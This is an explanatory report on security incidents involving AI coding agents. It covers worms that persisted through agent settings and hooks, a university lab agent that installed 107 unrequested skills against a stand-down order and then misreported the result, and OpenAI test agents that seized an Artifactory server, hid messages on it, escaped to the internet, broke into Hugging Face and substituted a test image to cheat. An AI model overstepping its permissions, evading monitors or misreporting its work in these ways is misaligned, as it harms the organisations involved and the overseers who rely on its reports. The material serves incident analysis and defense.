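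The VS Code route was also limited because, as WorkOS explains, VS Code does not run automatic tasks by default and asks once per project for permission. SafeDep wrote in its first article on Miasma that opening an affected project ran the malware "with no further interaction", which is accurate for people who had already given that permission. In a later article, SafeDep says that newcomers would first have seen a prompt, but that developers click through these prompts without reading them. SafeDep's scans counted repositories, so they do not show how many people opened one and ran the malware.

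Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that Shai-Hulud malware was still appearing in September, when the security company Aikido found a known version in four new package releases.

### Why removing the package was not enough

The worm's settings entries were in the project's repository, so uninstalling the package left them in place, just as uninstalling Superfish left its root certificate. Microsoft warned during the August wave that opening a project in Claude Code or VS Code could restart the malware after the original installation had finished. In icflorescu's case there was no bad package to remove, since the versions on npm were clean. npm 12 does not run packages' install scripts by default, which would have stopped the August malware from starting that way, but npm cannot control what an editor runs when someone opens a folder.

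The cleanup was still incomplete on June 11, when SafeDep scanned the 123 repositories on its public list. It found that 86 still held the malware, 21 were clean, and 16 had been deleted, disabled or made private. A new search found enough other infected repositories to bring the total back to 123, with infected files on 665 branches. This was an undercount because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch.

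SafeDep attributes the successful cleanups to security teams, but its examples include repositories belonging to individual developers as well as two from Microsoft. One of those developers, icflorescu, had published a way to detect the infection, so knowing about the problem may have mattered as much as having specialists. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* reports that five repositories were still distributing infected settings files on August 9, five days after that month's outbreak.

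Some maintainers removed the malware from only the default branch. The owners of metersphere/helm-chart, a project for installing a software testing platform, removed it from that branch on June 8, but three days later it was still on three others. A developer who switched to one of those would have had the infected settings again.

To find the malware, SafeDep checked every branch for a file with the name and location the worm always used, without opening the project or running anything in it. SafeDep also examined 808 commits, or recorded changes, that had introduced the malware. All but three carried the name and email address of a real maintainer, and the worm had given them false dates between 2013 and 2026. A search for unfamiliar authors or recent changes would have missed nearly all of them. Searching for a single file hash would also have been unreliable, because the malware file's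 hash varied from victim to victim.

According to Tenable, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma searched the developer's home folder for the settings of known AI tools and added a startup command there. Responders therefore also had to look outside the project, because deleting every infected repository would leave that command in place. A user-level setting can also take effect in projects the worm never touched.

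icflorescu replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but in June the attacker got into his repositories with a GitHub token created in January. SafeDep thinks the worm most likely stole it during the May 11 wave. GitHub groups all the tokens a user has given one application under a single authorization, and canceling one token leaves the authorization and the other tokens valid. SafeDep therefore advises people to revoke the whole authorization. Otherwise, an attacker with a token that still works can put the settings entries back after the owner has cleaned every branch.

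Revoking a stolen token could be dangerous. In the May 11 wave, the malware installed a background service that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home folder if it did not. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, published by the SANS training institute, warned that the August version would react similarly. Unit 42 found an installer for such a service in its sample, but nothing in the program called it. WorkOS suggests looking for the service before revoking the token, which is sensible under either account. The search has to be quick, because the attacker can use the token until it is revoked.

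Microsoft advised organizations to treat any computer that had run an affected package as potentially compromised, replace its credentials from a clean machine, and rebuild the affected systems. Downloading an infected branch onto a rebuilt laptop would undo that work. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) argues more generally that recovery has to cover every place where an agent keeps lasting state, such as its memory, plugins and hooks, because replacing the model does not change them.

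### Trust in a folder, given once

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI prompt them to confirm that they trust the folder, then load the project's settings if they do. This prompt is the main barrier between a stranger's repository and the developer's computer, and Anthropic has fixed several flaws that let a project get around it. According to Theory Delta, an online guide to agent tools, version 2.0.65 of Claude Code fixed CVE-2026-21852, which had let project settings redirect the tool's API traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* describes a flaw that let a project's settings suppress the prompt, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.53. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* describes a flaw that let a malicious project pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.84.

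Attackers can also change a project's settings after the developer has trusted it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a developer who trusts a project while its settings are harmless. Months later, someone with access to the repository changes a tool server's entry so that it starts a different program. When the developer downloads the latest version and opens the agent, the agent runs the new program without asking again. Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. None disputed the behavior, but all three closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability.

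Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they change, and that users should rely on normal practices such as code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI's reviewer also regarded the repository as already trusted, and worried that people would stop reading the prompt if they were asked too often. Several tools on one computer might each ask about the same change. Google said the behavior was intended.

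There is a reasonable case for this view, since a developer who runs a project's tests after each update already executes whatever its contributors have written, and nobody expects a prompt each time that code changes. Miasma also exploited this by altering the command that runs a project's tests. But people also open projects just to read them, which runs nothing from the project unless it has a hook or an automatic task.

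Mindgard mainly objects that users do not know they are agreeing to future changes. The people with access to a repository also change, so trust that a colleague gave in January extends to a contractor who joins in July. The wording of the trust question may add to the misunderstanding. Sergey (2026) reports in *TrustFall* that Claude Code used to warn about the tool servers in a new project, but by May 2026 asked only whether the user had created the project or trusted it. According to Mindgard, Gemini CLI did list the servers when it first asked.

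The worm waves are evidence that code review is not enough. The attackers used stolen tokens to write directly to branches, so in many cases no reviewer saw the change before it took effect. Requiring a second person to approve every change would normally block these writes, but the rule has to cover every branch that people open, and small projects often have only one maintainer.

Mindgard proposes that the agent store a hash of the relevant settings when the user approves them, check it at the start of each session, and show the user any difference before continuing. It expects few interruptions because hooks and tool server entries rarely change, but it offers no measurements. Other products already ask for approval again in some cases. Cursor began doing so in 2025, after Check Point showed that its approval was tied to a tool server's name, so a changed command under the same name was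 accepted without a new prompt. VS Code asks again when a tool server's configuration changes, but it asks only once per project about automatic tasks, such as those the worms added.

Datadog reports that by August 2026, OpenAI's Codex stored a hash of each hook's definition and skipped a new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it, while Claude Code had no equivalent review. The Codex check covers the definition but not the script that the hook runs, so an attacker could edit the script without triggering a review. The check also did not apply to tool servers, which Datadog used to run a program as soon as a user trusted the project. In Claude Code, Datadog used the project's settings to change PATH so that the agent ran a substitute for Git from inside the project.

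These results make the disagreement over prompts harder to settle. An agent that checks only hooks and tool servers will seldom interrupt anyone, but it will miss other settings and ordinary scripts that can do the same thing. Checking every file that could affect what runs would lead to Tripwire's problem with routine edits. Mindgard suggests something close to a middle course, which is to check the settings file and the scripts it names. That would have caught the entries the worms added to projects that developers had already trusted. But someone downloading an infected project for the first time would have no earlier version to compare, and would see only the original trust prompt.

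In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated a skill that ran ransomware after a single approval, because that approval also let it read and write files and download more code without asking again.

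## An agent that overwrote a university lab's skill registry

An AI agent at a University of Cincinnati research lab installed 107 skills that nobody had asked for and overwrote the index of the lab's own 17 skills. The agent had just received an ordinary social media thread about a new tool, which the head of the lab had forwarded for discussion. No attacker was involved. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct the incident, mainly from system logs, in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. The head of the lab stopped the agent within 12 minutes, but nobody found the overwritten index until three days later.

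### Six agents and an order to stand down

The lab used six AI agents in its daily work. The primary agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was always on, and took messages through Telegram. An oversight agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and independently reviewed the system's work. The other four handled research, writing, data analysis and mentoring. The primary and oversight agents left messages for each other in shared files, and the lab's principal investigator passed them on. The oversight agent ran only when the investigator opened a session, so a message could wait up to a day.

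Nothing checked the primary agent's commands before they ran. The agent had written guidelines to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", but also to "be resourceful before asking". Neither instruction took priority, and no rule covered installing software.

Six hours before the incident, the investigator told both agents about a command-line tool from Google that gives agents skills for email, calendars and documents. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had looked into the tool's security or shown that the lab needed it, and the investigator agreed to wait. The oversight agent then messaged the primary agent to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the order, but no setting on the computer blocked the tool.

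### Twelve minutes

The investigator later forwarded a thread that praised the same tool and included installation commands for human developers. The investigator asked only whether the agent had any insights from the day and did not ask it to install anything. The agent replied that the lab's systems were brittle and that the new tool was the solution. It cited real faults, such as a mismatched login token.

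The investigator, who usually mixed Spanish and English, answered "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent replied in Spanish that it would install the tool "with your approval", and ran the first command in the same turn without waiting for an answer.

That command stalled because the installer showed a prompt that the agent could not answer. A minute later the agent ran it again with an option that skips the prompt. The installer then added 107 skill folders and overwrote the registry, the file where the agent platform lists its skills. This removed the lab's 17 entries from the list but left their folders on disk.

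The agent next tried to log the tool in to Google's services, but the tool's program was not in any folder on PATH. It then installed the package for the whole machine, which also made the command available outside the project. The login failed again because it needed another Google program. The agent tried to install that program with administrator rights, but the operating system blocked it. About two minutes later, the investigator asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop, which it did.

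Cuadros and Maiga list administrator commands among the agent's tools, but according to the log nobody had configured that access, so an ordinary permission setting stopped the escalation. They think the agent would otherwise have set up credentials for email, calendar and cloud services. A single command installed all of the "107 unauthorized software components" cited in their abstract, so the figure overstates how much the agent did. They report no malicious code or lost data.

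### What each check found

| | Before | When the agent stopped | After 18 hours | After three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill registry | 17 lab skills | 107 new skills, no lab skills | Still overwritten | 17 lab skills |
| Skill folders | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| New package for the whole machine | Absent | Installed | Removed | Absent |

The oversight agent found the machine-wide package about 18 hours after the incident, when it listed such packages during a routine review. It removed the package and sent the primary agent a formal correction, but it missed the new folders and the overwritten registry. A forensic review found them three days after the incident.

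An unfamiliar package stands out in a list even if the reviewer has never seen the list before. The registry was harder to judge because it was in its usual place and full of plausible entries, but the lab's own 17 entries were missing. To notice that, a reviewer had to know what belonged there. Checking the disk for the lab's skills would have been falsely reassuring, because all 17 folders were intact.

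This does not explain why the oversight agent missed the 107 new folders, which were also additions and far more conspicuous than one package. Cuadros and Maiga say it missed them because the review covered packages but not the registry or the file system.

The primary agent's own report may have made matters worse. Also about 18 hours after the incident, it told the oversight agent that it had tried to install the new skills but failed because a Google program was missing. All 107 skills were in fact on disk, and anyone who believed the message would have had little reason to look for them. Cuadros and Maiga describe the oversight agent's discovery as independent, but do not say whether the message arrived before or after it. The lab could have checked for changes that same evening, because the investigator had known since the twelfth minute that the agent was installing something.

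A Tripwire-style comparison would have listed the changed registry and the new folders on its next run. The lab apparently could have run one, because the evidence for the case includes a comparison of the registry's old and new contents. Cuadros and Maiga now recommend comparing files and registries with their earlier state after every incident. They do not say whether any agent used the new skills during the three days, or whether the lab's own skills stopped working.

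After the first review, the lab updated its agents' core configuration with a "zero tolerance" rule on system modifications. The primary agent acknowledged the rule, as it had acknowledged the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga argue that software should enforce such decisions, but the repairs they list for the lab do not include a technical block.

### Whether the thread caused it

Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error". The agent had a specific order not to install the tool and a general instruction to be resourceful, and it acted on the general one. They suggest that the thread led it to do this by making the tool look like the answer to the lab's problems. They provisionally call it ambient persuasion when an agent takes an unauthorized action after reading ordinary content that nobody wrote to manipulate it. Of Anthropic's four reasons for dangerous actions,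 overeager behavior fits best.

The evidence that the thread mattered is thin. The logs show no comparable installation in the previous two weeks, when the agent had the same access, but two weeks is a short time. The agent had also recommended the tool six hours earlier, so it may have returned to its own suggestion. Cuadros and Maiga identified six persuasive features in the thread, such as a respected source and a promise of easy installation, but they did so after the incident and acknowledge that most technology announcements have similar features.

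Poor engineering may be a sufficient explanation. The agent had an unrestricted command line and contradictory guidelines, and nothing enforced the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga agree that these conditions were probably necessary, but they argue that open access alone would not predict two things the agent did: it used its "insights" to argue for the tool, and it spoke of approval while already acting. The first point is not very persuasive, because a model that has recommended a tool once may well recommend it again when someone asks for ideas. Cuadros and Maiga accept that one case cannot settle the matter, and propose an experiment that varies only the content.

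The agent's own explanation does not help much. In a debrief with the investigator, it wrote that the article had created "a critical weighting error in my reasoning", which closely matches the term in the paper. But Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as a story the model generated in response to the investigator's questions, not as a report of its internal processing. The agent's account also changed. When the investigator challenged it during the incident, it said it had mistaken "continué" for approval, but its unprompted message to the oversight agent about 18 hours later described only a technical fault. The debrief is also inconsistent about time, placing the order to stand down "earlier that day" in one passage and referring to what was known "yesterday" in another.

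Cuadros built and operated the system, took part in the incident and then analyzed it, which is another reason to give the logs more weight than the interpretation. The case for a technical block does not depend on the interpretation, because a block on installing software would have stopped the agent whether the thread influenced it or it was bad at following conflicting instructions.

### What laboratories publish about their own agents

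No AI laboratory appears to have published how often its agents change configuration without being asked. The closest figures come from companies that monitor their staff's use of agents, but those figures measure something else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' pre-release testing, says that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of the completions monitored inside the company. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one session. Anthropic does not give a rate per session, but if a typical session had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% could mean that the model did this in as many as one session in 50.

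When the classifier that approves actions in auto mode went down, a near-final version of the model wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, so that it could work around future outages. It then saved the method as a new skill, which later sessions could have used. In a few other cases, the model replaced the ending of an internal resource's address with the wrong one, such as .com instead of .org. Anthropic calls these address changes erratic but fairly harmless, and does not say whether any of the addresses were in a settings file.

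In another example, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. This resembles the "with your approval" message in Cincinnati. In less than 0.001% of completions, the model wrote scripts to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Auto mode blocked the one attempt of this kind that Anthropic describes in detail.

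These categories all involve working around a restriction, so an agent that switches a project to another registry when no rule forbids it would not clearly belong in any of them. The lab's agent had an order against the tool, but no rule mentioned the skill registry. In an engineering article, Anthropic warns that more capable models often reach a goal by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

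According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, or agent runs, over five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, but employees would probably have missed a quiet change to a settings file.

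The monitoring has gaps. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only Claude Code traffic and missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. OpenAI says that less than 0.1% of its traffic is unmonitored, but its monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to its 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

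Anthropic has also searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, for a much more serious kind of action (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and no others as severe. It did not cover edits to local settings, so the result doesn't show how common those are.

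### Rates from studies and tests

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, but it gives no rate for unrequested changes. It counts a failure only if the agent went against what the developer had said or meant and the developer then objected in the conversation. It excludes anything the agent decided to do by itself. These rules keep the reviewers from guessing at what a developer would have wanted.

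The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) does count such actions. On system tasks, agents broke its rules on leaving the environment intact in up to 53% of cases, for example by installing dependencies or running a Git command that can switch branches or discard edits. They created test or draft scripts that nobody had requested in up to 79% of runs. Both figures are the highest rates in the results, and the 53% includes actions that many developers would not mind. Installing a package also does not necessarily change where later packages come from.

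Anthropic's best-known figures from 2026 measure how often models use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

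*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a separate test, Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. The test distinguishes between reaching outside and misusing what is there, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reported that they misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

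These rates describe a related problem, but they don't show how often agents change configurations. An agent may read a password outside its sandbox without changing any settings, and it can point npm at another server without leaving the sandbox. The scenarios are also designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

The rate was high in another test, but the conditions were quite different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The task was to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

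Siren offers some experimental evidence on how the wording of instructions affects agents, which Cuadros and Maiga could not test with one incident. According to Faisal, five of the six models reached outside less often, by 23 to 26 percentage points, when Anthropic removed text that gave them broad authority over the machine or told them to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. This fits the idea that "be resourceful before asking" contributed to what happened in the lab, although that agent ran on a Gemini model and Siren tested only Claude.

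Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its limits made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped, because it gave the models an alternative to exploiting the gap or abandoning the task. With both measures and auto mode in place, the models still reached outside the sandbox in up to 3.7% of scenarios.

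## OpenAI's package server, May to July 2026

On June 26, 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained administrator control of the server that supplied software to their test environments. They created accounts, installed plugins and changed other settings. OpenAI found these changes nine days later, after the agents overloaded the server and caused an outage. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8 agents had found another way through the server to the internet, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

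### One server for many isolated environments

The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. In its technical report of August 26, 2026, OpenAI explains that each training or test run had its own container, an isolated environment with a command line and other tools. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package registries, so the containers fetched packages from internal mirrors such as Artifactory, which had its own internet connection for that purpose. Some runs also had limited web access through a separate cache.

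Artifactory was therefore a trust anchor for every container that installed software from it. It was also a shared space they could write to, because many containers logged in with the same credential. OpenAI's table of events lists this as a reader credential, but agents could store files with it. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which agent made a request, and OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to track what each model did.

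*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another's downloads. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the incident.

### Notes between agents in May

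The message board grew out of tasks that agents could not complete. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive links it could not open. It tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory, but left a file on the server. OpenAI's table of events lists an earlier file, from April 20. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this with the shared credential alone, without exploiting a security flaw.

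By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access.

OpenAI began training another experimental model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier agents had left there. OpenAI was training it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the model later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

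### Nine days with administrator control

At 8:15 p.m. UTC on June 26, agents taking a test called ExploitGym exploited another flaw and obtained administrator rights on Artifactory. In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Within 22 minutes of obtaining administrator rights, the agents had created two administrator accounts. They downloaded a plugin that evening, and by June 29 they were using plugins to run commands on the server. They also added repositories, the sections in which Artifactory stores packages, and changed related settings. These changes were on the server, so they remained when an individual agent's run ended.

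People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on three occasions before they found these changes:

| Date | What they saw | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A scan of the research network | On-call responders | The test continued |
| July 4–5 | An outage of Artifactory | Incident responders | They found the accounts, plugins and other changes |

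The alert on June 27 was the best chance to find the changes early. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan may have seemed less alarming than one from ordinary software.

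By then the two administrator accounts had existed for more than three hours. A state snapshot that compared the server's administrators with an approved list would probably have revealed them. If OpenAI had taken one every six hours, as Elastic does with its npm settings, the accounts would have appeared by about 2:30 a.m. on June 27. An intruder with administrator rights might have falsified the list, but one of the new accounts had "admin" in its name, so the agents had made little effort to disguise it.

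Nobody connected the three observations in time. OpenAI writes that neither the message board nor the importance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders" in charge of the July response. It is unclear whether those leaders never heard about the board or heard about it and did not see why it mattered. The June 27 responders knew about the board, so part of the security organization had the information eight days before the discovery. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, mentions the team that saw the board in May but omits the June alert.

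OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also argues that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Each observation had a less worrying explanation when considered alone. An odd way for agents to communicate could look like a research problem, a scan could look like part of a hacking test, and an outage could look like a reliability failure.

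The agents' written reasoning contained more direct evidence. When one agent discovered it had administrator rights, it wrote a plan to create a new user. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' reasoning, but mainly for its internal coding agents and not for research tests like this one.

The activity was discovered because the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on July 4. Responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service the next day. An agent with the same access that sent fewer requests would not have caused the outage, and the accounts and plugins could have stayed in place longer.

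### Repairs and a second way out

OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, kept a copy of its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 1:16 a.m. UTC on July 6, less than six hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new research containers, blocked the vulnerable functions, and limited the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog that day. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

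These repairs closed the route that agents had used to become administrators. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6. Testing resumed on July 7, and an agent opened a public website at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, when the new server had been online for less than 47 hours. OpenAI attributes the escape that followed to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

Later on July 8, agents also began leaving messages in a part of Artifactory that required no login, so removing the shared credential did not prevent this. OpenAI notes that it had trained the main model while the first board existed. Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but did not change what the model had learned. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main new board between July 8 and 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

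The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. As the agents looked for ways to cheat, they turned to Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They eventually ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

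That same day, agents exploited another Artifactory flaw and stole the key the server used to sign login tokens. This key is a trust anchor, because Artifactory accepts any token signed with it. The agents used the key to make themselves administrators again.

On July 13, agents running on a different experimental model found the stolen key material in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to regain administrator access, and from there they took control of a wider research cluster. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this second takeover, because anyone with the key could create new administrator credentials. No alert led OpenAI to the takeover until July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory.

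OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening. By the early hours of July 20, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from the research environment.

### Altered software in the cache

None of the published investigations found that a test environment had received an altered software package. But in an attack that began on July 9, agents replaced a container image, the bundle of files from which a container starts. They got Artifactory to store an altered image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a related hacking test. The altered image would have given an agent control of the program it was supposed to attack, making the test easy to pass.

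OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other environment had downloaded or run the altered image. Wijk and colleagues saw agents place altered programs in the cache but never saw the server deliver one. They suspected the plan might never have worked, because the test system might never fetch its targets from that cache. OpenAI, which knows the system better, writes that the altered image could have run if the system had created or restarted the relevant container.

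On July 13, agents also got the server to store a malicious package they had made. The package was meant to attack the server itself, not to replace one that other containers were likely to install.

These findings all concern the rebuilt server. Much less is public about the nine days before the rebuild, when agents with administrator rights could presumably have replaced packages directly. OpenAI lists the accounts, repositories, plugins and settings it found, but does not describe comparing the stored packages with their public originals. It preserved the old server's storage, so it may still be able to do this. Without that comparison, the lack of reported tampering is weak evidence that none took place.

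Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company verified its own container images and published packages and found them clean. This finding does not cover what OpenAI's server supplied to OpenAI's containers.

### Where the accounts differ

JFrog gives the most favorable account of the repairs. In an update to *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company writes that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline unless the two days are counted from the discovery on July 5, because agents had gained administrator rights on June 26 and internet access a month before that. "Fully patched" could only have meant protected against the flaws known at the time, since agents exploited new ones from July 8 onward.

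Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, writes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. More flaws kept appearing, and in September the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed reports that attackers were exploiting another one (*JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)*, 2026).

JFrog and OpenAI also describe the shared credential differently. JFrog describes an upload credential "left behind", which suggests that somebody forgot to remove it. OpenAI says it gave agents the credential on purpose so that they could install packages. If so, the mistake was mainly that the credential allowed more than installing packages required.

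OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role on July 21, in a statement that described models escaping during one evaluation and did not mention the events of May and June. The statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally. The team had noticed the attack on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its own systems, which it announced on July 16. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

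OpenAI made the connection on July 20. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed when OpenAI realized its models were responsible as an open question.

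By comparison, Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security records, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. It ended the agents' access about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response could have been faster too.

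The companies also disagree about the number of attackers, probably because they had different records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which attributes about 17,600 recovered actions to "the agent". Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' transcripts and message board, count roughly 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face worked mainly from logs on an outside machine that the agents operated through, so it would have had difficulty telling how many were involved.

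Hugging Face concluded that the purpose was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. They had AI models classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Many agents had both aims, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

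Either way, the agents gained nothing. By July 9 they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The independent review adds little about the nine days before the discovery. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review's scope as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI set the starting date at June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public account of who saw the June alert and what they did about it comes only from OpenAI.

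### Reduced safeguards

OpenAI deliberately ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without a second model reviewing risky actions. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but about 5% of the agents in the attack used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

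These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving models a product's software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. But the missing safeguards do not explain the whole episode, because the message board and the first forbidden internet access came from training runs in May, before the ExploitGym attacks. Turning off refusals also made it more important to isolate the containers, and that isolation depended on a server that every agent could reach.

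### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI's plan for isolation is the most detailed. It requires high-risk code from models to run inside virtual machines, which separate it more strongly from the underlying computer. Each virtual machine should have two independent sets of network controls around it that neither the machine nor a compromised service can change. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services so that they no longer offer an easier route out. High-risk tests may reach outside material only through a cached service, and only when a task needs it.

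OpenAI removed the shared credential during the July repairs and now intends to monitor identity and access activity across its research systems. Its plan does not describe what kind of login agents will use for shared services in future.

Changes to alerts address the decision of June 27 more directly. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test kept running even after responders had confirmed that agents were misusing Artifactory. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules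 about who may order a pause.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using examples from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of misbehavior. The claim also does not establish that the monitors would have caught the first administrator access in June.

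The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported in September that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. OpenAI also plans to have its models regularly test whether important security rules still hold. These tests could compare a server's administrators and plugins with an approved list, but OpenAI does not mention that check.

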